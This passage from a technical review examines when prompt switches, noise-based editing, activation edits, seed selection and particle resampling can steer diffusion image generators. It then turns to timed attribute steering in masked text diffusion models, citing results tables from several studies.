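The deadline for adding a concept depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, a cat can be added to a living room later than a horse can, and a baby can be added to a playground later than to a bus stop. Medical scrubs have a later deadline in a hospital than in a street, while a suit has a later deadline in a street. The two-point model with unequal classes suggests that this is because a scene that rarely contains horses starts with low odds of one, and the prompt has to overcome those odds as well as whatever is already settled in the state. An average deadline for "animals" may therefore be wrong for a particular animal.

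Removing a concept is harder than adding it. When Sammani and colleagues began with the concept and switched to the neutral prompt, removal stopped working considerably earlier in the run than insertion did. They suggest that the opening prompt primes the model. The wording of the neutral prompt may matter as much, because an image of an old person already fits "a realistic photo of a person", so the prompt doesn't steer the sampler towards a younger one. Switching to a prompt for a young person would be a fairer test of whether age can still change.

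The insertion curves look dependable. In checks on Stable Diffusion 2.1, four vision-language models gave closely matching curves for animals, and rewording the prompts moved the curves slightly without changing their shape.

### What a late switch preserves

Sammani and colleagues then used the curves to edit pictures, switching prompts at the step where the average success rate for the type of concept being edited reaches a chosen level. They tested 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each. In the table, "similarity to the original" compares the edited and unedited pictures using CLIP features, and "direction of change" measures whether the picture changed in the way the prompt did.

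| Method | Similarity to the original | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at 30% success | 0.934 | 0.101 |
| Switch at 50% success | 0.889 | 0.139 |
| Switch at 70% success | 0.835 | 0.168 |
| Switch at 90% success | 0.768 | 0.196 |
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.063 |

NTI+P2P and Stable Flow are existing editing methods that work through the network's internal layers. Sammani and colleagues recommend switching where the success rate is between 50 and 70 per cent, and they state that their method beats both on every measure. This is true for the switch at 50 per cent, but at 70 per cent their edited pictures resemble the originals less than NTI+P2P's do.

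The averages also overstate how much of the original picture survives a successful late switch. A failed edit leaves the picture almost unchanged, which raises the average similarity. If half the edits fail, the average of 0.889 combines near-copies with pictures that changed more. The table does not report similarity for successful edits separately.

### Editing by adding some of the noise back

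Prompt switching requires a run that is still in progress, but one can edit a finished picture by adding noise and then denoising it, as in the noise-and-return test. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) used this method to turn rough paint strokes into realistic pictures. A chosen time t₀ sets the size of the added noise, σ(t₀). The result ranges from the painted guide itself at t₀ = 0 to an unrelated picture at t₀ = 1.

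More noise lets the sampler correct more of the unrealistic strokes, but it also erases more of what the user painted. For reasonable guides, Meng and colleagues found that t₀ between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well, and that one value usually worked for a whole task. An all-white guide needs more noise because it is far from any real picture. For interactive use, they suggest a binary search in which the user sees a result and asks for more realism or faithfulness, and the program adjusts t₀.

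They also prove a limit on the change. If the squared length of the score never exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared distance between the guide and the result, for a picture of d numbers, is at most

σ²(t₀) [Cσ²(t₀) + d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)]

The limit grows with the noise, but it applies only to distance from the original. Changing the background colour could move the output as far as changing the animal.

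The two-point model can distinguish such changes. Suppose a picture has several independent features, each with two equally common versions, and α = 1. The two versions of the subject (dog or volcano) lie 10 units either side of their midpoint, and two versions of a surface texture lie 2 units either side of theirs. Suppose also that a prompt for either change produces the requested version in 95 per cent of runs that start from pure noise, so it adds log 19 ≈ 2.94 to the log-odds. If we noise a picture with the unwanted version until the separation is s and then denoise it with the prompt, the requested version appears with probability

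average of sigmoid(2.94 − 2s² + 2sZ)

where Z is a standard normal random number. For a feature that the prompt does not mention, the chance of survival is the clone agreement rate at that s. Numerical integration gives the following results.

| Noise σ | Requested texture appears | Requested subject appears | Unmentioned small feature survives | Unmentioned large feature survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
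| 2 | 64% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 4 | 89% | 4% | 60% | 99% |
| 10 | 94% | 64% | 52% | 78% |
| 20 | 95% | 89% | 50% | 60% |

Here "small" features differ by as much as the two textures do, "large" features differ by as much as the two subjects do, and 50 per cent survival is no better than chance. σ = 4 is a good choice for changing the texture, because the edit works in 89 per cent of runs and nearly always leaves the subject alone. Changing the subject in 89 per cent of runs requires σ = 20, which preserves little of the original composition and none of the small details. If the user can discard failures, σ = 10 is better, because three attempts with fresh noise give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and each attempt keeps an unmentioned large feature 78 per cent of the time.

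These noise levels apply only to the example, because a guidance scale above 1 would raise the success rates and features in real pictures are not independent. The order of the changes matches practice. *Generating Fine Details of Entity Interactions* (2025) partly re-noises a first draft and denoises it with a more detailed prompt. When denoising restarts late, the shapes and colours of large objects rarely change. The detailed prompt did worse when denoising started from pure noise, where the model tended to leave things out, such as the snow bunny in "A Rabbit Sculpting Snow Bunny". Keeping the draft's layout can therefore help the edit as well as restrict it.

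### Edits inside the network

A prompt affects everything in the picture at once, while editing the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, can in principle target one object or property. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) edits activations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a dog or a cartoon look, so adding one to the activations should add that thing to the picture.

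Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of generation, each with 5,120 directions. They edited the central block of the network during one stage at a time. To change the layout, they strengthened an object's directions in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single direction across the whole picture.

| Stage | Part of the run | Layout edit: strength | Layout edit: object in the chosen quarter | Style edit: success | Style edit: LPIPS from the original |
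|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | First 40% | 4,000 | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | Next 40% | 400 | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | Last 20% | 1,000 | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

To judge the layout edits, Tinaz and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the centre of each of ten kinds of object and checked which quarter of the picture it fell in. Chance is 25 per cent, so the late edits had no effect. The early success rate is high, but the early edit was also ten times as strong as the middle one, so the comparison varies strength as well as timing. The early edit needed that strength because some connections carry unedited information around the central block. The middle edit already distorted the pictures at its lower strength, which suggests that a stronger one would not simply have moved the object.

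The test for style was lenient because an edit passed if it raised the CLIP similarity between the picture and the concept's word labels by any amount. A meaningless change would pass about half the time, and final-stage edits passed 78 per cent of the time even though Tinaz and colleagues describe their effect as minor texture changes. The average rise in similarity is more informative, at 0.021 for middle-stage edits, 0.007 for early ones and 0.006 for final-stage ones.

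The choice of concepts also favoured the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues picked three directions (cartoon, painting, and sea and sand) by inspecting pictures at the middle step, then found counterparts at the other stages by comparing word labels. A poor match could weaken an edit regardless of its timing. However, varying the strength of the early cartoon edit produced different compositions and never a consistent cartoon. This agrees with the high LPIPS and is hard to attribute to the edit being too weak.

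A more direct way to insert part of a prompt is through the attention layers, where the prompt's words influence the picture as lists of numbers called keys and values. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies the few layers that control written words in a picture, such as the lettering on a sign, and replaces their keys and values with those from a prompt containing different words. Starting the replacement slightly after the beginning of the run preserved more of the picture and made the new lettering more accurate. The chosen starting points were timestep 46 for Stable Diffusion XL and 26 for Stable Diffusion 3. If these count down from the usual 50 and 28 steps, the edit skips only the first few. Apparently, an edit that doesn't need to change the layout can wait until the layout has formed without any loss.

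For video, *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) provides related evidence from runs that were observed but not edited. It tracks a statistic called demand, which differs between prompts that a model follows and prompts that it fails to follow. Demand over the first quarter of the run ranks prompts almost exactly as demand over the whole run does. The paper concludes that failure is settled while the layout forms. However, the step-by-step curves come from only 47 prompts, and a later edit might still have repaired a video whose failure was predictable early. For prompts about the order of events, one model's curve had the opposite sign from the result for the full set of prompts.

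### Replacing the subject

Contrary to what the retriever and volcano test suggests, a late prompt can replace the subject if the new subject fits the existing layout. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts*, wanted an image of a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday. When FLUX was given this prompt throughout, it produced a night scene with a moon, because it associates howling wolves and bats with night. They then started with a prompt for a dog and a bird at midday and switched to the full prompt later. The scene stayed in daylight while the dog became a wolf and the bird became a bat. When they started with a rat instead of a bird, the opening steps left no room for a flying animal, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

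*ATLAS* (2026) finds something similar in a different kind of generator, which draws a coarse version of the whole picture and then adds finer scales. After the third or fourth scale, changing the prompt had little effect on several visual properties but could still change the object's identity. In another example, Tinaz and colleagues used local edits during the middle stage to try to move a book to the upper left of a picture. The book stayed where it was, and a teacup in that corner turned into a second book.

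"Commitment to a subject" may therefore mean commitment both to a layout that can hold only certain subjects and to a particular subject within it. Turning a retriever into a volcano requires changing both. These pictures are illustrative examples, so they show that late replacement is possible but not how often it succeeds. A suitable experiment would switch between many pairs of subjects, some similar in shape and some not, and record at each step how often the original subject disappears and how often the new one appears.

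The usual side effect of switching prompts during generation is a hybrid image, which is sometimes the aim. In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) switched prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to blend pairs such as a lion and a cat. They tested switches at points such as steps 6 and 18 of 25. When the two subjects looked very different, an early switch almost erased the first and a late switch added too little of the second. The best step for the switch depended on the pair, and reversing the prompt order could produce a quite different animal. In a study with 100 participants, no blending method was best for every kind of pair.

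Starting with a stand-in subject is not always the best way to use a changing prompt, either. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a system to choose prompts for different stages, starting from instructions modelled on those of Huberman and colleagues. After training, the system stopped using stand-ins and supplied gradually more detailed prompts instead. However, its instructions asked for better-looking pictures in general, whereas stand-ins are meant for prompts that conflict with what the model usually generates.

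### Adding to the subject

An addition needs less of the picture to change, so it can usually start later. Accessories are the clearest case with a measured rate. They still appear in half of the runs when added with 41 to 53 per cent of the run remaining. But a new object has to fit into the space left. Huberman and colleagues asked for a desert and added a snowman at various points. A snowman added at step 5 of 50 came out smaller than one added earlier, even though nine-tenths of the run remained. They warn that an object added without a placeholder may not appear at all.

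The insertion rates of Sammani and colleagues would not show this side effect, because a tiny snowman and a large one both count as present. Someone who cares about size or position would therefore need to intervene earlier than τ₅₀ suggests. The layout edits support this, since they could place an object in a chosen quarter only during the first 40 per cent of the run.

Two additions can also affect each other's timing. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a coat and snow could be added together about as easily as separately, but asking for a woman and a sketch style together moved the deadline for both later. A schedule based on single-concept deadlines could therefore start some combinations earlier than necessary.

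### Changing the style

The evidence on style appears contradictory. Style is among the first features to settle in prompt-switching experiments. For a bowl of fruit in Stable Diffusion XL, the success rate for changing the style this way reaches zero about halfway through the run. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, activation edits change style best in the middle stage, and early edits fail to impose a style.

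Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish the latest point at which a change can start and still work from the period during which it is active. A style prompt introduced early remains active through the middle of the run, while the early activation edit stops after 40 per cent of the steps and the original prompt controls the rest. Style may need guidance in both stages, first to set the broad colours and then to establish the brushwork or outlines. In *PromptPaint* (2023), early prompts similarly tended to determine form and colour and later prompts the details, although even an early change sometimes had little effect.

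The side effects depend on the stage. Early style edits changed the picture almost completely (average LPIPS 0.653), while middle-stage edits changed it substantially but kept the objects in place. Late prompt changes can also alter the style unintentionally. Olearo and colleagues found that switching late from one subject to another sometimes removed fine detail and made the picture look like a cartoon.

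An experiment could test each stage separately by using a style prompt for a fixed number of steps and then restoring the original prompt. If the style survives only when those steps fall in the middle, prompt changes and activation edits both work on style at the same stage. If the style survives only when the steps are early, the difference between the two sets of results comes from the methods or the models. Repeating the experiment with a new subject or a new object would show the earliest as well as the latest steps at which a prompt change can replace a subject or add an object.

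## Can one choose the outcome before the window, or move the window?

Besides intervening while a run's outcome is settling, a user can get a particular result by choosing a starting noise that already leads to it, or by running several samples and keeping the promising ones. A model's designer can also change the noising process or the schedule to move the critical window or give it more steps.

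### Choosing the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fixes the whole image, even though fresh noise could still change its class. In the two-point model, suppose a run starts at s = 0.05 with z = 2, further towards +μ than about 98 per cent of starting noises. The deterministic sampler always takes it to +μ, while the stochastic sampler does so only 55 per cent of the time because the noise added later outweighs the starting noise. Choosing a seed therefore controls the outcome much more reliably with a deterministic sampler, but one must first find a suitable seed.

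The seed visibly affects layout because the prompt leaves layout open. A prompt for a cat produces a cat in nearly every run but doesn't specify whether it sits on the left or the right, so chance differences between the two halves of the noise can decide the side. *EliGen* (2025) states that the starting noise typically determines layout in ordinary text-to-image models. According to the summary in *Penalizing Boundary Activation for Object Completeness in Diffusion Models* (2025), Mao and colleagues found that certain blocks of the noise tend to produce specific content, and they changed those blocks to control parts of the picture.

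Users can also construct a suitable starting noise. *Consistent Image Layout Editing with Diffusion Models* (2025) pastes the objects from a picture onto a blank background in the desired positions, runs the deterministic sampler backwards on this collage to t = 0.7, and blends the result with random noise to keep the outputs varied. Because the starting noise contains information about the target, this method is closer to editing a picture than to searching for a seed that happens to work.

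According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some seeds produce a picture that matches the prompt even under weak guidance, while others drift away from it under strong guidance. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) distinguishes between selecting seeds from a large pool and optimising a given seed. Its method selects seeds by the network's attention during the first denoising steps, so it needs no extra training or separate data set of good seeds.

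The best-known learned optimiser, NPNet, takes a random seed and the prompt and outputs a correction that turns the seed into "golden noise". This takes little compute once the network is trained. *Golden RPG* (2026) points out that NPNet uses one summary of the whole prompt to adjust every position of the noise in the same way, so it cannot distinguish "red apple on the left" from "blue cup on the right". NPNet may therefore be least useful for layout, where the seed matters most. Searching for a good noise separately for each prompt avoids the training, but *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such searches as unstable and says they need much more compute than generating several pictures and keeping the best.

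That simple method, best-of-N, is the baseline for the others. In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested it on GenEval, a set of 553 prompts with automatic checks of objects, counts, colours and positions. They kept the picture scored highest by ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. With Stable Diffusion XL, the GenEval score rose from 54.0 per cent for one picture to 63.0 for the best of four and 69.2 for the best of eight. The number of network evaluations rose in proportion, from 200 to 800 and 1,600. Their sampler also added random noise during each run, so best-of-N selected whole runs, and reusing only a winner's starting noise would not reproduce its picture.

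More samples helped much less with positions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 placed objects correctly for 5 per cent of the position prompts with one picture, and for 7 per cent when ImageReward picked the best of eight. If every prompt had the same 5 per cent chance per picture, eight pictures would include a correct one about a third of the time. Either the successes come from a few easy prompts, or ImageReward often fails to pick the correct picture when there is one. Solving either problem with a larger pool of seeds would take a lot of compute.

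### Keeping the promising runs

Best-of-N finishes every run, including the hopeless ones. Feynman–Kac steering, from Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, abandons weak runs partway through and copies strong ones into their places:

1. Start k runs, called particles, from independent noises.
2. At chosen steps, compute each particle's denoised estimate and score it with a reward model r.
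3. Draw k replacements from the current particles, favouring those with higher weights.
4. Continue each replacement with its own fresh noise, and return the finished picture with the highest reward.

The method targets the distribution proportional to p(x_0 | prompt) exp(λr(x_0)), where λ sets how strongly the reward counts. Each resampling can weight particles by exp[λ(r_now − r_before)]. When these weights are multiplied along a run, everything cancels except the final exp(λr), so with enough particles the method reaches its target even if the intermediate scores are poor. With few particles, the intermediate scores matter a great deal. Singhal and colleagues used four particles, λ = 10 and a reward between −2 and 2, so a lead of 0.5 in reward multiplies a particle's weight by 148.

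The text-to-image runs used another weight, based on each particle's highest reward so far. With four particles in Stable Diffusion XL, the average GenEval score over all particles was 63.3 per cent with this weight and 60.3 per cent with the difference weight. Weighting by highest reward could also make the particles less varied, because high-scoring particles fill the population faster.

The copies need fresh noise to become different pictures, so *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), which applies the method to protein structures, resamples only at steps where the sampler adds noise.

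### When to resample

The program cannot select for a feature that has not yet settled, and once every relevant feature has settled, copies of the same run no longer differ in any way that matters. Resampling therefore helps most after one feature has settled and before the next one does, as an example with eight partial samples shows.

Suppose the prompt requires a layout that one run in eight produces and a detail, settled later, that one run in four produces. The two are independent, so one run in 32 has both. At the end, a perfect judge picks a finished picture with both if there is one. When the program resamples, it replaces its eight runs with copies of the ones that seem to have the right layout.

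| When the program resamples | Chance that a finished picture has both features |
|---|---|
| Never (best of eight) | 22% |
| Before the layout has settled | 22% |
| After it has settled but before the judge can see it, keeping one run at random | 11% |
| After the judge can see the layout, before the detail has settled | 59% |
| After both have settled | 22% |

In the successful case, at least one of the eight runs has the right layout 66 per cent of the time, and eight copies of that run then have a 90 per cent chance of including the right detail. In the third row, the program discards seven runs that already differ in layout and keeps one that has only a one-in-eight chance of having the right layout. Resampling too early is harmless if the layout is still undecided, but harmful if the layout has settled and the denoised estimate is still too blurred for the judge to assess.

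Su and colleagues varied the time of a single resampling and measured image quality. Resampling worked best in the middle of the run, while early resampling helped little or did harm. They found that early rewards were less reliable than later ones for ranking runs, which they attribute to reward models being trained on sharp pictures when early estimates are blurred. They say late resampling has little effect because the structure of the picture is already fixed. The effect of timing on quality agrees with the example, but image quality combines many features and doesn't show when any one of them settled.

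Their remedy has two parts. The first starts with many particles and gradually reduces their number, so that the search is broad while the runs can still change. The second increases λ linearly from zero over the run, which gives early scores little influence. They report better pictures than earlier methods produce with the same number of network evaluations.

Other work on resampling reaches similar advice in different ways. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) notes that near pure noise the state contains almost no information about the target, so all the weights are nearly equal. It proposes estimating the best resampling window once and reusing it in later runs, since recalculating the weights at every step would take too much compute. *Reverse Diffusion Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) delays resampling until a step that the user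 has to tune. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) finds that resampling alone can remove too many lines of descent, and that adding a rejuvenation step makes the estimates less variable.

### Does resampling beat independent runs?

Two groups compared Feynman–Kac steering with best-of-four, both using ImageReward and 100 stochastic steps. Their GenEval scores, in per cent, were as follows.

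| Model | Measured by | One run | Best of four | Feynman–Kac, four particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Singhal and colleagues | 44.1 | 54.6 | 54.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Gourabathina and colleagues | 45.3 | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Singhal and colleagues | 55.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Gourabathina and colleagues | 54.0 | 63.0 | 61.4 |

Most of the improvement over one run comes from having four pictures to choose from. Resampling raises the score by up to 1.4 points in one study and lowers it by up to 1.6 in the other. With one picture per prompt, each score has a standard error of about two points, so these results don't show whether resampling helps or hurts. Singhal and colleagues found a clearer gain in ImageReward score, from 0.800 to 0.927 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the method selects for that score.

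Evaluating noisy states more accurately appears to help more than the choice of weights. Singhal and colleagues steered an unconditional model towards one of the thousand ImageNet classes, using four particles and classifier guidance. When an ordinary classifier scored the denoised estimates, the average probability of the requested class was 0.59 or 0.65, depending on the weights. With a classifier trained on noisy images, it was 0.88 for both choices of weights. However, the new classifier also supplied the guidance, so the improvement could have come from better selection, better guidance or both.

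TRAILMIX, a method from Gourabathina and colleagues, gives the judge clearer images. It pauses at a few checkpoints and finishes a rough preview from each particle, using a small number of large steps. The judge scores the previews, and the original particles then continue from where they stopped. Because the preview is a definite picture instead of a blurred average, it can reveal a layout that has settled but is not yet visible in the denoised estimate. But if a state could still become a dog or a volcano, the preview shows one of them clearly and may be wrong about the outcome. Singhal and colleagues describe a fuller alternative that needs more computation. It finishes several samples from each state and combines their rewards, which amounts to running a clone test on every particle.

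TRAILMIX also adjusts how strongly it selects. Let s_i be the score of particle i's preview and h_i the weighted score that it inherited from the last checkpoint. The weights are

w_i ∝ exp(βs_i − h_i)

and the program uses the smallest β at which the weighted average score reaches a chosen target. If four previews score 0, 0, 0 and 1 at the first checkpoint and the target is 0.5, then β = log 3 ≈ 1.1, and the best particle gets half the weight. A fixed strength of 10 would give it more than 99.9 per cent, leaving no protection against a misleading preview.

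With four particles, TRAILMIX scored 56.3 per cent on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 69.4 per cent with Stable Diffusion XL, about the same as best-of-eight. It used 928 network evaluations instead of 1,600, but 12 reward scores instead of 8. On RareBench prompts that combine several unusual objects, it scored 69.0 with Stable Diffusion XL, against 62.7 for best-of-eight and 60.0 for Feynman–Kac steering. With only two particles, it did worse than both on GenEval. Because GenEval and RareBench don't use ImageReward to score pictures, the results are reasonable evidence of better control over what appears in a picture. TRAILMIX differs from Feynman–Kac steering in both its previews and its selection strength, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reading the outcome earlier.

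### Moving the speciation time

All these methods leave the critical window where it is. Lu and Tang (2026), in *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, move it by changing how noise replaces the data. Their noising process is

dx = −(I + Q)Ux dt + √2 dW

where dW is fresh noise, I is the identity matrix and U is a symmetric matrix that sets how fast each direction of the data shrinks. Q is antisymmetric (swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign) and makes the state circulate as it shrinks. This circulation makes the process non-reversible, but the final noise has the same distribution for every Q.

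Without Q, the direction that shrinks most slowly retains information longest. Q adds circulation, which carries that information into directions that shrink faster. Lu and Tang use a theorem from earlier work, which shows that the best Q raises the slowest rate to the average of all the rates. They place speciation where the middle of the noisy density becomes unstable, which is at s = 1 for two equally common points.

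An example in two dimensions shows the size of the effect. Suppose the directions shrink at rates 0.2 and 1.8, and the two classes differ only in the slow one, with variance Λ = 1,000. Without Q, the formula is

t_S = log(1 + 0.2Λ) / (2 × 0.2) ≈ 13.3

With a circulation of strength 2, the same criterion gives t_S ≈ 2.6, a fifth of its value without Q. Lu and Tang call such a change an acceleration of speciation, but t here counts from the clean data, so if both samplers started at the same t, the one with Q would settle the class much closer to the end of its run. The sampler with Q can also start at a much smaller t, because its data turn into noise sooner. If each run starts where s = 0.1, the window's place in the run hardly moves, with the class settling 46 per cent of the way through without Q and 51 per cent with it.

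Lu and Tang tested several choices of Q on mixtures of two Gaussian clusters by cloning trajectories. The clone agreement curves for different Q differed in clock time, but dividing time by each predicted t_S aligned the transitions near 1. A simple Q with equal entries above the diagonal shifted speciation more than the theoretically optimal choices, which are optimal only for the long-run rate. The time of collapse onto training examples did not change. Lu and Tang's explanation is that Q cannot change the total rate at which volumes shrink. Their simulations agree with this explanation, but it is incomplete because their criterion also depends on the volume of the added noise, which Q can change.

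Their results cover only Gaussian mixtures, and they leave learned networks and real data to future work. In current image generators, the usual noising process shrinks every direction at the same rate, so Q only rotates the data and leaves t_S unchanged. To shift t_S, a designer would have to choose unequal rates and train a new network. A successful shift might improve speed, but it would not make any particular class more likely, because an exact reverse process still reproduces the proportions in the data.

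### Giving the window more steps

A schedule can leave the noising process alone and change only where the sampler takes its steps. Stančević, Handke and Ambrogioni (2025), in *Entropic Time Schedulers for Generative Diffusion Models*, place them so that each removes an equal amount of uncertainty about the finished picture. With α = 1, that uncertainty changes with the noise level at the rate

dH/dσ = (average squared error of the denoised estimate) / σ³

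The network's training loss already estimates this error, so finding the schedule takes little extra computation. Equal steps in entropy were clearly the best choice on a set of 15 separate points, but on photographs they produced unrecognisable pictures. For continuous data, the entropy falls without limit as the noise approaches zero, which places too many steps near the end. Stančević and colleagues therefore multiply the rate by σ, a correction that follows from the optimal schedule for a single Gaussian.

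The rescaled schedule improved quality most when there were few sampling steps. In EDM2-XXL with a stochastic first-order sampler, it lowered FID on 512-pixel ImageNet images from 30.39 to 13.38 at 16 steps and from 3.81 to 2.60 at 64. It gave worse results than the standard schedule with second-order samplers, which use two network estimates per step.

These measurements cover speed and quality and don't show whether one can control the outcome. The schedule also doesn't specifically target the moment when the class settles, because choosing among a thousand classes removes at most 10 bits of uncertainty, while the details of even a small photograph account for thousands. A schedule for class choice would have to use the class entropy instead. Even then, extra steps would only make the sampler follow its equation more accurately, unless some form of guidance used them to favour a target.

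Late-start sampling skips the stage before symmetry breaking. When Raya and Ambrogioni started ordinary samplers later and later, FID stayed roughly constant up to a threshold and then worsened sharply. For fast sampling, they drew the starting state from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the noised training images at the chosen start time, and used all the steps in the rest of the run.

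On 64-pixel CelebA faces, starting at timestep 400 of 1,000 lowered FID from 36.66 to 23.79 with ten stochastic steps. On 64-pixel ImageNet images, a late start with ten deterministic steps lowered it only from 38.21 to 36.25. Each start time was the one with the best FID among several tried, so the theory explains why a late start can work but did not predict when to start. The method is presented as a proof of concept because its covariance matrix becomes too large as images grow. A 64-pixel colour image needs about 150 million entries, and a 512-pixel one would need over 600 billion.

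The late start also restored some of the variety in the faces. Raya and Ambrogioni used an automatic classifier to assign racial categories to 50,000 faces and found that an ordinary five-step sampler overproduced the majority category, while the late start did better. The late start affects which outcomes occur, but only by bringing the whole population of faces closer to the training data.

Starting generation late would give control over the output's class if the starting state came from the requested class. In the two-point model, a stochastic run that starts from a noised copy of +μ ends at +μ as often as clone pairs agree at that noise level, so a later start makes the class more certain. Raya and Ambrogioni fit a single Gaussian to all the data, so their starting state favours no class. Fitting a Gaussian to each class would require only labels, but generation would have to start late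 enough for the classes to be distinct and early enough for one Gaussian to describe every kind of picture within a class.

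## Do text generators have windows in which steering works?

Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't change gradually the way an image can. A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with a row of blanks and filling in some of them on each of many passes. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, writes one token at a time from left to right. In both, the outcome depends on a long series of random choices, so researchers can ask when it settles and whether steering works best at that point.

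### Noise that flips symbols and noise that hides them

The theory of speciation for continuous data transfers most directly to symbols that flip at random. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* analyses strings of N symbols, each +1 or −1, in two classes. The symbols average +m in one class and −m in the other. At each noising step every symbol flips with probability β/2, so after t steps its correlation with its original value has shrunk to (1 − β)^t. The analysis treats the noisy string as a set of weakly interacting magnets, which become unstable when

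(1 − β)^(2t) Λ = 1, so t_S ≈ log Λ / 2β

Here Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix with its diagonal set to zero. Apart from the step size β, this is the formula for continuous data. For two equally common classes with N = 1,000 and m = 0.5, Λ is about 250. With β = 0.01, speciation occurs at about step 276 of the noising process. Each symbol then matches its original only 53 per cent of the time, but the 1,000 symbols together still carry some information about the class. The formula agrees with simulations and with tests on a model trained on handwritten digits in pure black and white.

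Most diffusion models for text hide tokens instead of flipping them, so a visible token is correct and a hidden one gives no information. In the same example, about four visible symbols would give as much evidence about the class as all 1,000 flipped symbols do at t_S.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, calculate the window for an even simpler case, two fixed strings that differ at d positions. If each position is hidden with probability t, the choice between them remains open only while all d are hidden, which has probability t^d. With d = 100, the choice is settled in half of all runs once 0.7 per cent of the positions are visible, and in 99 per cent of runs by 4.5 per cent. Doubling d roughly halves the width of this window, whereas with Gaussian noise the width hardly depends on the number of dimensions.

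A few words such as "goalkeeper" or "shareholders" can establish a text's topic, even though real texts on different topics are not certain to differ at any fixed position. We should therefore expect a masked model to fix the broad topic very early.

### Timed steering in masked diffusion models

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured when topic (sports or business), sentiment (positive or negative) and style (formal or informal) emerge in four diffusion language models. Two of the models, MDLM and SEDD, have 124 million parameters each, and the other two, LLaDA and DREAM, are much larger. As in the activation edits on image models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find directions inside the network that correspond to each attribute.

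They first fed the models partly masked texts of both kinds and kept the directions whose activation differed most between them. They then let the models write freely, selected the texts that a classifier confidently assigned to one kind, and recorded the activation of those directions at every step. Finally, they divided the run into eight blocks and calculated each block's share of the growth:

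f_b = growth in activation during block b / total growth over all blocks

Zhou and colleagues count a fall in activation as zero growth. In the deepest layer of MDLM they examined, topic reached half its growth by step 22 of 1,024 and sentiment by step 232. The first block contained 71 per cent of topic's growth. In LLaDA, sentiment grew early, with about 72 per cent of its growth in the first block, while the growth of topic and style was more spread out. In DREAM, all the growth came in the last two blocks, and they suggest this is because DREAM was built from an autoregressive model.

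Topic emerges early in MDLM, which fits the theory of masking, but activation growth measures commitment indirectly. A direction may respond to words only after they appear, even if earlier steps had already made those words likely. Cloning half-finished texts, as in the tests on images, would measure commitment directly.

The steering method adds a multiple of each attribute's directions to the network's activations. In the adaptive schedule, the strength during block b is

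α × f_b / (largest f in the run)

so steering is strongest where the attribute grows fastest. The number α sets the overall strength. Uniform steering uses α throughout, and an on/off window, modelled on the guidance interval of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, uses α only while the attribute is emerging.

A short calculation shows why concentrating the push at some steps might help. Suppose a push α_t at step t shifts the attribute by s_t α_t and damages the text by ½c_t α_t². Making α_t proportional to s_t/c_t then achieves a given shift with the least damage. If c_t is the same at every step and s_t follows MDLM's topic profile, with the remaining 29 per cent spread evenly, the best schedule produces about twice the shift of uniform steering for the same damage. Zhou and colleagues cannot observe s_t or c_t, so they use activation growth as a stand-in for s_t/c_t.

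### What the schedule improves

For each method, Zhou and colleagues generated 200 texts at each of 20 strengths and chose the strength that gave the most control while meeting minimum quality standards. They measured control as a classifier's average confidence that the text had the requested attribute. They measured quality by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text (lower is usually better), and by fluency, which a language model rated from 1 to 5. The table gives averages for steering one attribute at a time, in the order unsteered, uniform, on/off window, adaptive.

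| Model | Control, % | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 / 89.5 / 89.6 / 89.1 | 46.0 / 86.3 / 88.5 / 59.7 | 2.32 / 2.06 / 2.07 / 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4 / 97.7 / 96.5 / 89.1 | 48.1 / 83.8 / 67.7 / 48.9 | 2.23 / 2.00 / 2.10 / 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1 / 95.0 / 91.6 / 84.8 | 7.1 / 35.2 / 5.1 / 5.5 | 3.56 / 2.56 / 2.64 / 2.97 |
| DREAM | 30.8 / 99.5 / 99.2 / 98.8 | 8.6 / 35.8 / 26.7 / 20.8 | 3.75 / 2.05 / 2.08 / 2.21 |

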